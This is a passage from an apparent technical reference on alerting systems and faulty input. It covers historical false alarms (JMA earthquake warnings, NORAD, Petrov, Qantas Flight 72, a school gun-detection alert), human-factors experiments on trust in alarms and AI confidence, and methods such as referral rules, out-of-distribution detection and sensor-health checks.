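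A later presentation by the Japan Meteorological Agency, *平成25年8月8日の過大予測事例への対応について* (2014), reconstructs the sequence. Three stations near the epicentre detected the small earthquake. Noise then appeared in the data from a seabed seismometer off Mie Prefecture, and the software treated it as strong shaking from the same earthquake. The three stations' agreement that an earthquake had occurred did not prevent the fourth reading from making it appear much larger than it was.

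On the day of the warning, the Japan Meteorological Agency blamed a noise problem in the underwater seismometer, according to The Japan Times' *Agency quake alert was false alarm* (2013). Two weeks later, the agency's *８月８日16時56分頃の緊急地震速報の過大な震度予想の原因と対処について* (2013) gave a different cause. The fault was in a relay station on land that received the seismometer's data by cable. A receiver there attached invalid timestamps to the readings, and a defect in the station's processing software turned these readings into large noise.

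The fault was therefore in the data path, though it first looked like a sensor fault. Technicians replaced the land-based receiver the next day, and the agency reported no invalid timestamps after that.

Because the software still had to be repaired and the same error could have affected other seabed instruments, the agency stopped using all five seabed seismometers on that cable for earthquake warnings. It estimated that this could delay warnings of earthquakes near them by 2 to 12 seconds. The restriction lasted two months, until 10 October, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *東南海ケーブル式海底地震計データの緊急地震速報への利用再開について* (2013).

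A network of instruments that measured actual shaking on land provided an independent check. Four minutes after the earthquake, the agency published a notice that none of these instruments had recorded noticeable shaking. The notice came too late to stop the warning, and the agency later acknowledged that it had failed to spread the correction quickly and widely.

The Japan Meteorological Agency then changed the procedure. Its *配信資料に関する技術情報（地震火山編）第384号* (2013) sets a target of two and a half to three minutes, instead of about five, for notices after an exaggerated warning. The new wording also includes a direct statement to the public that strong shaking did not occur.

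The Japanese system made a larger error on 16 October 2026, when it warned of a magnitude-9.9 earthquake near the Kuril Islands. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9 and occurred near Kamchatka. The agency cancelled the warning about eight minutes later and attributed it to an internal information-processing error. As in 2013, the software had greatly overestimated the size of a real earthquake.

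### American missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Missile-warning systems have the same problem as earthquake-warning systems, but in a more extreme form. Officers would have only minutes to respond to a real attack, and responding to a false alarm could start a war.

On 9 November 1979, displays at several US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command responsible for detecting such attacks, had been testing its software, and simulated attack data had entered the live warning system. The US General Accounting Office describes the error in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). Because the data was designed to imitate a real attack, a check for implausible values would have been unlikely to reject it.

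Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have supplied the data for a real warning and found that none had detected an attack. They identified the warning as false within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD later moved software testing to a separate facility, which made it harder for simulated data to reach the live system.

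The next failure was in communications. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later, they showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

A failed 46-cent computer chip caused NORAD's false alerts of June 1980. NORAD's communications equipment continually sent test messages to the command centres to show that the links were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. The failed chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so a message that meant "no missiles" could arrive as a report of two, 200 or more. The sensor data and NORAD's own assessment were correct, and the error arose later, in the communications equipment.

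This was possible because test messages and real warnings shared a format, so a small error could turn one into the other, and because the receiving equipment had no effective way to detect that the number had changed. If the sending computer had calculated a checksum, a short code derived from the message's contents, before the message reached the faulty chip, the receiving centre could have detected the alteration and rejected the message.

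Officers at Strategic Air Command called NORAD, whose staff saw no attack on their own displays. The command centres' displays also did not match one another. The original sensor data were an independent check because they did not pass through the failed chip. NORAD left the equipment in the same configuration in the hope of reproducing the fault, and the same false warning appeared again on 6 June.

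Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated these incidents in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They reported that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate missile-warning data and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Almost all of these evaluations attracted no public attention, so the famous cases are a selective sample.

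The totals show that officers frequently had to interpret the system's output. They are not a false-alarm rate for the sensors, because many routine conferences concerned real missile tests and space launches.

### The Soviet warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

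The Soviet government did not publish an investigation, so the evidence is weaker than for the American incidents. Most of the public account comes from later interviews with Petrov and from Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. Some of it relies on recollections given years after the event.

According to these accounts, sunlight reflecting from high clouds had produced the signal. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against the darkness of space. When the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up near the autumn equinox, the satellite's data were uncorrupted but ambiguous, because the reflected light resembled exhaust.

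The high reliability rating did not resolve this ambiguity. Petrov later recalled that a detection had to pass nearly 30 levels of verification. If those checks all analysed the same satellite signal, passing them showed that the signal consistently looked like a launch, but could not rule out sunlight that looked the same.

Petrov used other information to judge the alert. Staff who examined the satellite's visual image could not see a missile, and he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars offered a more independent check, but they could not detect missiles until many minutes after launch, when the missiles rose above the horizon.

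Petrov reported the alert to his superiors as a false alarm before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. The radars later detected nothing. He said afterwards that he had been only about 50% sure, so his decision is poor evidence that a person can reliably recognise a false warning. Another officer with the same information might have reported an attack, and Petrov might also have reported a small real attack as a false alarm.

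### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched downwards at 37,000 feet, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

In this case, the automated system moved the aircraft's controls as well as issuing warnings. If the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air, the wings can stall, or lose lift. The flight computers therefore monitored the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the airflow, and pushed the nose down if that angle became dangerously large.

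Three units supplied the angle of attack. Unit 1 began producing brief false values of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees. The investigators found that it had probably labelled altitude data as angle of attack. The unit did not mark these values as invalid.

The flight computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2, and compared each value with the median of all three units. If either differed too much from the median, the computers held the last valid average for 1.2 seconds, so a single short spike was harmless. If the disagreement lasted more than one second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.

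Two spikes could defeat the filter if the second arrived at the wrong moment. The table simplifies the sequence.

| Time after the first spike begins | Unit 1 | Angle the flight computers use |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | Average of units 1 and 2, about 2° |
| 0 seconds | About 50° | Last valid average, about 2° |
| 0.5 seconds | 2° | Last valid average, about 2° |
| 1.2 seconds | About 50° again | New average, including the spike |

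At 1.2 seconds, the computers resumed using the current average without first rejecting the second spike. Neither spike lasted long enough to disqualify unit 1. The computers then commanded a sharp nose-down movement to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later a similar sequence caused a second, smaller drop.

The flight computers already had the information needed to reject the spike, because units 2 and 3 both read close to 2 degrees. Despite the redundant sensors, a timing gap in the software allowed the one faulty unit to produce the command. This could not have happened if the computers had used the median as their value, instead of only using it to test the other readings.

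The false commands were brief. The captain pulled back on his control stick, which at first seemed to have no effect, but the aircraft responded once the false command ended. The crew also received stall and overspeed warnings, which together suggested bad data. They diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely. Airbus later changed the algorithm.

The Bureau identified only three occasions on which this model of unit had failed in this way, in more than 128 million hours of operation. Only the failure on Flight 72 led to a sudden dive. The filter would have passed tests with single spikes, because its flaw appeared only when two spikes were separated by a particular interval.

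### The gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for guns, classified what he was holding as a possible firearm. Police arrived in several cars, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

The camera showed no sign of malfunction, and its image was accurate but ambiguous. The student said he had been holding the packet with both hands and one finger out, and that police told him it looked like a gun in the picture.

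People reviewed the image before police became involved. Omnilert told the BBC that its review team verified the detection within seconds and passed it to the school district's safety team. Omnilert's reviewers relied on the same ambiguous image as the software, so their agreement added less evidence than a view from another camera or a report from someone near the student would have.

In a second review, the district's safety staff then correctly decided that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal confirmed the cancellation in a letter to families and said she had reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. School officials later explained that she had not realised the alert had been cancelled. The cancellation therefore did not stop the response, much as USGS's deletion notices failed to reach subscribers in 2015.

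Police officers resolved the error when they searched the student and found no gun. The search did not rely on the image, but it came only after they had confronted him with their weapons drawn. Omnilert acknowledged that the object was not a firearm and said its process had "functioned as intended", since the software had flagged a possible threat for people to verify. That account covers only the company's part of the process, which ended when the safety staff marked the alert as resolved. The school still needed a reliable way to tell everyone who had received the first message that the alert had been cleared.

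## Experiments on people who receive alerts

Stanislav Petrov and the school principal in Baltimore County each dealt with a single alert, so their cases can't show how people usually treat unreliable ones. Experiments with larger groups show that people generally respond to fewer alerts as false alarms become more common, but most will check an alert instead of ignoring it if they can see the data behind it. In the main experiments on checking, those data were always correct, but they might not be if a sensor had failed.

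### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means doing nothing while the system is silent. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In the paper's experiment, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a yes-or-no warning. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout. Invalid warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the continuous information the students were judging.

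In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later analysed what determines compliance and reliance. Other researchers predicted from this work that false alarms would reduce compliance and misses would reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction with 32 students. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's reading left its permitted range, as it did in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced these failures aloud.

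| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Response time after a correct alert | Students' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone distinguishes failures from normal readings. A score of zero means they do no better than chance. Students with the aid that gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid.

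The effect of misses matched the prediction. Students responded quickly to the few alerts they received, and they watched the gauge closely enough to catch about 95% of the failures that the aid missed. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students responded slowly to real alerts and still accepted 35% of the false ones. Their average tracking error while the aid was silent was 243, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect aid or no aid.

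Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that students looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster. This would have made sense in their experiment, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start. People have less reason to check in advance when an alarm is silent for days.

Other results are mixed. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) recorded where people looked during simulated drone flights. Misses drew participants' eyes away from a surveillance task, and false alarms delayed their response to alerts, as the prediction implies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment with false alarms in which participants ignored warning sounds whether overall reliability was high or low. It also cites driving-simulator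 studies in which compliance stayed about the same when the false-alarm rate changed.

### Responding to some alerts and not others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested alarms with a precision of 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the precision, responding to about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all or none.

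Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. If a share $p$ of alerts is true and the person responds to a random share $p$ of them, the share of correct decisions is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

When 25% of alerts are true, a person who matches that rate by responding to a random 25% of alerts is correct 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alert would be correct 75% of the time. Matching also leaves three-quarters of the detected events without a response. In the earlier tank example, where a miss is as bad as 38 false alarms, the best strategy would be to respond to every alert.

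*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found less matching. In the first of four experiments, 56 students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic to order supplies. An alarm flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad.

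In the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%, and to almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. Individual students behaved very differently from one another, although the low average looks like matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

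The "cry-wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after repeated false ones. In this experiment, ignoring alarms was rational when precision was low, because participants lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. Ignoring them would be dangerous in a real plant where a miss could cause an explosion.

### When an aid stops helping

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an automated aid must be for people to do better with it than without it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports that they put the break-even point at about 70% reliability. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so the break-even point for a particular task could be quite different.

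Later results were broadly similar. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable helped people detect signals, but one that was 60% reliable did not. Both imperfect aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were also 60% reliable, and people performed no better overall with either than without an aid.

The 70% figure is a poor guide for alarms about rare events. Reliability in such studies usually means the share of the aid's judgments that are correct, including correct silences. The example near the start of this reference had 18 hits and 931 correct silences in 1,000 hours, a reliability of about 95%, but 73% of its alerts were false. A disconnected alarm would have a reliability of 98%, because only 20 of the hours contained an event.

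Schuler also pooled 22 studies of how people respond to automated aids. As precision rose, people followed more alerts without checking them. Following became more common than checking when about 70% of alerts were correct. For silences, this happened when about 60% were correct. Both figures are uncertain because the data on checking came from only three studies of alerts and two of silences. They also describe what people did, which was not necessarily the best choice.

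### Letting people check the data

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could open an image that showed whether a container was really bad. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision, no one ignored 90% or more of the alarms, and most students checked nearly all of them. As a result, students handled 98% of alarms correctly, compared with 87% at 90% precision, where they more often responded without checking.

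Checking slowed the students down. At precisions of 50% or less, they completed about 61 orders in each half of the experiment, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where students could not check. At a precision of 10%, someone who checks every alarm spends about 80 seconds per real event found. An intensive care bed with 187 audible alarms a day, the average in the San Francisco study, would require about 25 minutes of such checks daily.

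In a third experiment, lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task in the fourth experiment reduced checking more. Students had to exchange coolant as well as place orders and inspect containers. The group whose alarms had a precision of 10% ignored most of them, and three of its 12 students ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50%, checking was still the most common response.

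These experiments also provide evidence against Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms reduce reliance. In the second experiment, students whose alarms were 90% false almost never checked containers that the system had passed, because 98% of those passes were correct. When 93% of passes were correct, students checked about 40% of the passed containers, even though they received fewer false alarms. The results may differ because Dixon and colleagues' students could check by just glancing at a gauge.

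The image in Manzey and colleagues' experiments was always accurate, so it worked as a perfect independent sensor. An operator who checks an alert from a stuck gauge by looking at the same gauge will see the reading that triggered it. The school staff who reviewed the gun alert had to judge the same ambiguous image as the software. A longer history of readings may expose some faults, such as a reading that hasn't changed for an hour, but Manzey and colleagues did not test whether people recognise bad data.

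### Alerts that show likelihood

A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", instead of a single alert. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea with a tracking task and a display of four numbers that might contain a signal. They concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. However, Schuler reports that only six students took part, though they completed roughly 8,000 trials, and that the four-level alarm outperformed a yes-or-no alarm only when tracking was difficult.

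Manzey and colleagues cite later work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. But Schuler describes a 2017 radar experiment in which a likelihood alarm changed people's tendency to report a target without improving their ability to tell targets from other objects.

People may also make poor use of an accurate certainty estimate. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if half the trials contained signals and its threshold was neutral. People working with it still performed poorly, and they combined its information with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

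Graded alerts are most useful when the data are ambiguous, because a weak signal produces a lower grade. They can mislead when the data are corrupted. Suppose the earlier tank alarm labels readings from its threshold of 3.72 up to 5.36 as "possible" and higher ones as "likely". A faulty gauge again returns any value from −11 to 10, and faults are 100 times as common as events.

| Grade | Precision if the gauge never fails | Precision with gauge faults |
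|---|---|---|
| Possible | 31% | 5% |
| Likely | 99.9% | 2% |

With faults included, the "likely" alerts are less trustworthy than the "possible" ones, because faulty readings can fall anywhere up to the top of the scale, while real events cluster around 5.36. An operator who gave priority to "likely" alerts would respond to more false alarms for each real event. The grades would help with these faults only if the system accounted for the faults when calculating the likelihood.

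### When an AI's stated confidence is wrong

Recent experiments have tested how people respond to misleading AI confidence, though the researchers set the confidence figures directly. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI judged more common and how confident it was. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common in the animation, so it gave no useful information, and people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

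The AI was right half the time in every group. Its confidence could be reasonably informative, too high, too low, or reversed (higher when it was wrong).

| AI's confidence | Participants correct, first 10 trials | Participants correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled how people translate the AI's confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

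$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its confidence. After each answer, the model adjusts both in proportion to the error in $v$. Participants began with a positive $w$, meaning they assumed that higher confidence meant greater accuracy. With reversed confidence, 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, and their average $w$ ended near zero, compared with −2.15 for those who learned it.

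People can therefore correct for consistent overconfidence if they get frequent feedback. A sensor fault makes this harder because it may change the meaning of the confidence figures without warning. Degraded data can also remove the information people need. In each of Li and Steyvers' groups, an ideal observer could use the confidence figures to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. But in Ferdous's darkest photographs, the model's internal confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so people could not have learned to judge its answers well from that confidence.

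High stated confidence doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdict on whether someone was lying, then made their own judgment. For the less accurate AI, the average gap between the two was about 6 points when the AI was indecisive, 23 when it was very confident that the person was telling the truth, and 40 when it was very confident that the person was lying. Part of the increase may reflect more extreme verdicts, since even someone who ignored the AI would be further from an extreme verdict.

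*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards an AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. This made most users' self-confidence less accurate. If the same happened in a control room, an overconfident alert could make an operator who wrongly decides to respond too sure of that decision.

None of these experiments gave people an AI whose confidence was wrong because its input had degraded. They also didn't test whether people would notice the change when a familiar, well-calibrated system started receiving bad data.

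### Rare events, high stakes and little time

Events are far more common in these experiments than in most real monitoring. Failures occurred in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials. Even the lowest precision Manzey and colleagues tested works out to about five bad containers in every 100, or roughly one every three minutes. Sessions this short can't show whether an operator who has had only false alarms for a year would stop checking.

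Participants also had little to lose. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct answer, up to 50 cents, and Manzey and colleagues penalised misses and false alarms equally. The students in Manzey's study nevertheless checked almost every alarm when only 10% of alarms were correct, perhaps because the chemical-plant story made a miss feel worse. People might be even more cautious in real danger, but a needless shutdown or evacuation could also have much worse consequences than a mistake in an experiment.

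Participants in these experiments got better feedback than operators usually get. Li and Steyvers' participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Manzey and colleagues gave students 100 practice trials with feedback, then showed them how often the alarm had been right and wrong. Hospital staff seldom receive such a count, and a count made before a sensor broke could be misleading.

Some people also have no time to check an alert before they must act. ShakeAlert's false warning in December 2025 predicted that strong shaking would reach Carson City in about seven seconds, less time than a single check took in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment.

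## Tests of methods for catching bad input before it raises an alert

When an alert leaves no time for a person to check it, the system has to catch bad input by itself. Engineers have tried passing uncertain cases to a person, detecting input unlike the training data, checking the sensors' health, and giving doubtful sensors less weight. Each method catches some faults but causes delay, extra work or missed events. Most fail when a shared fault leaves every channel looking normal.

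### Abstention and Chow's rule

An alerting system can have a third output besides alert and silence, which is to refer the case to a person. Chow's rule, which dates from research on character recognition in the 1950s, gives the range of probabilities in which referral is the cheapest choice. Let $p$ be the probability of an event given the readings. A miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm $c_F$, as before. A referral costs $c_R$, and we assume that the person always finds the right answer in time. The expected costs are

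$$\text{alert: } (1-p)\,c_F, \qquad \text{silence: } p\,c_M, \qquad \text{referral: } c_R.$$

Referral is cheaper than both alternatives when

$$\frac{c_R}{c_M} < p < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_F}.$$

If the penalty for a referral, $c_R$, is too high, no value of $p$ satisfies both conditions and the system should never refer a case. If misses and false alarms both carry a penalty of 1, the system should refer every case in which the confidence is below $1 - c_R$.

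In the earlier tank example, a miss is as bad as 38 false alarms. Suppose a referral is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. The system should then refer cases with a probability between 0.26% and 90%, which correspond to readings between 3.29 and 4.81. The table compares this rule with the single threshold of 3.72. Both rules are designed for a working gauge, and the last two rows show the results with a faulty one.

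| | Single threshold | With referral |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per million quiet windows | 100 | 1 |
| Referrals per million quiet windows | – | 500 |
| Events that trigger an alert | 95% | 71% |
| Events referred | – | 27% |
| Events missed | 5% | 2% |
| Faulty-gauge windows that trigger an alert | 30% | 25% |
| Faulty-gauge windows referred | – | 7% |

Referral removes about 99% of the false alarms from quiet windows but only a sixth of those from gauge faults. Because faults cause most of the false alarms in this example, the total falls by about a fifth.

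The rule is correct only if $p$ is correct. At a reading of 5.36, a model that ignores faults gives a 99.4% probability of an event, so the system sends an alert. A model that includes faults gives about 8%, so the system refers the case under the same rule. At a reading of 10, the second model gives a probability of about two in a million, so the system neither sends an alert nor refers the case. This avoids a false alarm but leaves a broken gauge in service, so the system also needs a separate fault warning for maintenance staff.

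Many classifiers have the first model's defect because nobody trained them on faults. Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests showed that, as a result, the benefit of withholding uncertain answers shrank to nothing under heavy cloud and noise.

### Scores for a single input

Another approach checks whether the input resembles the training data. The simplest detector flags any input for which the classifier's confidence falls below a cut-off. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, describe a limit on how well any such detector can work. The share of abnormal inputs it catches, minus the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags, cannot exceed the total variation distance between the confidence distributions for normal and abnormal inputs.

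For all five ImageNet-trained image networks, this distance was below 0.2 when tested on photographs of ten animal species absent from the training data. Any cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of normal images could therefore catch at most 21% of the photographs of new species.

Other detectors use more than the final confidence. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far the network's internal description of an input lies from those of the training classes, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared such scores with softmax confidence and with methods designed to predict a classifier's mistakes in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They tested them on six image datasets with several kinds of change, including corruption and new classes.

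They measured the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The next table shows this average for vision transformers, with Mahalanobis distance as the alternative to softmax confidence.

| Training data | Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undamaged | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 1.0% | 1.6% |
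| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed with new objects | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed with house numbers | 40.4% | 41.0% |

Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on every kind of test except new classes. Detectors of unfamiliar input did better mainly when the new images were very different from the training images, and even then the Mahalanobis distance didn't always do better (last row).

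Softmax confidence came first in this comparison, but it can still let many errors through. With a small convolutional network instead of a transformer, the average error rate among the kept answers on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 29%. Standard 32-bit arithmetic also rounds many very high confidence values to exactly 1, so the system can no longer rank them. For the CIFAR-10 transformer, this lowered the probability that a correct answer outranked a wrong one from 95% to 86%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit arithmetic or temperature scaling before the softmax.

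The later tests by Li and colleagues in 2025 and Su and colleagues in 2026, described earlier, confirm that confidence is a weak way to recognise unfamiliar images. Both groups measured whether the detector flagged unfamiliar images, whereas Jaeger and colleagues measured whether it caught the classifier's errors. A detector that is poor at flagging unfamiliar images can still be reasonably good at catching errors if the classifier gets many of those images right.

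### Testing a batch of confidence values

Sun and Lampert propose KS(conf), a method that compares the distribution of a system's recent confidence values with the distribution recorded when the system was known to be working. Comparing hundreds of inputs this way can reveal a change in confidence too small to see in a single input.

During calibration, the program records the confidence for many normal inputs. From these it builds a function $F$, where $F(c)$ is the share of normal inputs with confidence of at most $c$. In service, it collects $m$ new confidence values, applies $F$ to each and sorts the results as $u_1 \le \dots \le u_m$. If nothing has changed, these numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test statistic is the largest gap between their actual distribution and an even one:

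$$\text{KS} = \max_k \max\!\left(u_k - \frac{k-1}{m},\; \frac{k}{m} - u_k\right).$$

For a chosen probability $\alpha$ of a false warning, the program sends a fault warning when the gap exceeds approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, the limit is about 0.16 for 100 inputs and 0.05 for 1,000. Suppose a dirty lens lowers confidence so that 60% of values fall below the old median, and the largest gap is 0.10. A batch of 100 would usually pass the test, but a batch of 1,000 would usually fail.

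Sun and Lampert compared KS(conf) with simpler tests, such as one that checks whether average confidence has dropped. With batches of 1,000 and a 1% false-warning rate, KS(conf) detected every change in their main comparison. The average-confidence test completely missed four of the ten new animal species, including the bobcat, on which the networks were more confident than on familiar images.

The number of images KS(conf) needed depended heavily on the fault and the network. The table gives the smallest tested batch size at which it always detected the change.

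| Change to the images | Most sensitive network | Least sensitive network |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate blur | 30 | 300 |
| Brightness cut to a fifth | 100 | 10,000 |
| Moderate noise | 300 | 10,000 |
| 10% of pixels stuck at black or white | 100 | 300 |
| 80% of pixels stuck at black or white | 10 | 1,000 |
| Very weak noise | not detected with 10,000 | not detected with 10,000 |
| Left and right swapped | not detected with 10,000 | not detected with 10,000 |

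At one image a second, 300 images take five minutes and 10,000 take nearly three hours. A false alert could go out after the first bad image, so the test mainly limits how long a lasting fault goes unnoticed. It would do little against brief spikes like those on Qantas Flight 72.

More damage can make a fault harder to detect. With NASNetAlarge, the most accurate network tested, detecting the fault took 30 images when 60% of the pixels were stuck but 1,000 when 80% were. When all the pixels were randomly black or white, the network labelled every image "window screen", and its average confidence was higher than on undamaged photographs.

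A frozen camera is easier to detect. If every image in a batch is the same, every $u_k$ has the same value, so the largest gap is at least 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.29 for a batch of 30. Sun and Lampert found that 30 images were enough. A cut-off applied to one image at a time can't detect this fault when the frozen image is ordinary.

However, the formula for the limit assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent. Sun and Lampert drew their normal batches at random from a large collection, but a camera above an empty car park produces nearly identical images all night. KS(conf) could wrongly flag those images as a frozen picture. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that video would need a different calibration procedure, and so would most sensor streams.

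### Checking the health of sensors

Engineers can also test the instrument directly, without using the classifier's confidence. The winning program in the 2015 hospital competition did this by checking each signal for corrupted stretches.

Blocked rain gauges are hard to detect because they report zero, which is also the most common correct reading. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) tested four ways to find them by comparing each gauge with others in the network. The data came from 81 weather stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya. Tematelewo simulated blockages by replacing a gauge's readings with zeros until the end of the year.

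The simplest method compares a gauge's daily rainfall with the median of its neighbours. A day counts as evidence of a blockage if the median is above zero but the gauge reads zero. The method issues a fault warning after enough of these days in a row, ignoring days when the median is also zero. Any rain in the gauge resets the count. The other methods predict the rainfall from a distance-weighted average, a joint Gaussian model of the network, or a model that estimates separately whether it rained and how much.

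The table shows the shortest average delay at which each method missed at most 5% of blocked gauges and at most 20% of its warnings were false. In these tests, 5% of the gauges were blocked, at random locations.

| Method | Oklahoma | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Median of neighbours | 50 days | 130 days |
| Distance-weighted average | 16 days | 70 days |
| Joint Gaussian model | 16 days | 75 days |
| Separate models for occurrence and amount | 10 days | 20 days |

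The delays are long because dry days provide no evidence of a blocked gauge. Rain at the Kenyan stations was less frequent and more local, so a wet day at one station was weaker evidence of rain at its neighbours. A flood could go undetected during the weeks before a blockage is found. Sending a warning after a single suspicious day would shorten the delay, but technicians would make more wasted visits.

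The fastest method is also the hardest to use, because it needs at least a year of past data for each station and its neighbours and can't run on a day when any of those neighbours fails to report. In the African network that supplied the Kenyan data, missing reports stop more than half of the station models from running on a typical day.

A sandstorm can block several neighbouring gauges at once. If more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, their median reading is zero, so the simplest method treats a rainy day as dry. At the edge of the Kenyan network, none of the four methods met the limits on misses and false warnings once three or more neighbouring gauges were blocked together.

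Tematelewo then developed methods that assess all the gauges together. One version starts by giving every gauge a weight of 1 and predicts each reading from the others. If a reading is improbable, the program lowers that gauge's weight and repeats the predictions. Gauges at the edge of a blocked group still have working neighbours, so their weights can fall first. Their false zeros then affect the predictions for gauges deeper inside the group less.

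The joint version of the Gaussian model took 42 to 48 days to detect groups of six to eight blocked gauges inside the Oklahoma network, compared with 54 to 60 days for the original. The joint version still needs working gauges outside the group. In practice, Oklahoma's operators find blocked gauges much faster by comparing their readings with weather radar, which the same dust can't block.

A system that has a record of which sensors have failed can work around them well. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast traffic by combining data from many road detectors. When a detector stops reporting, the software usually substitutes that detector's average from the training data. The model processes this average like a real reading and mixes it into a summary used for every location,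 so one failed detector can worsen forecasts for working ones.

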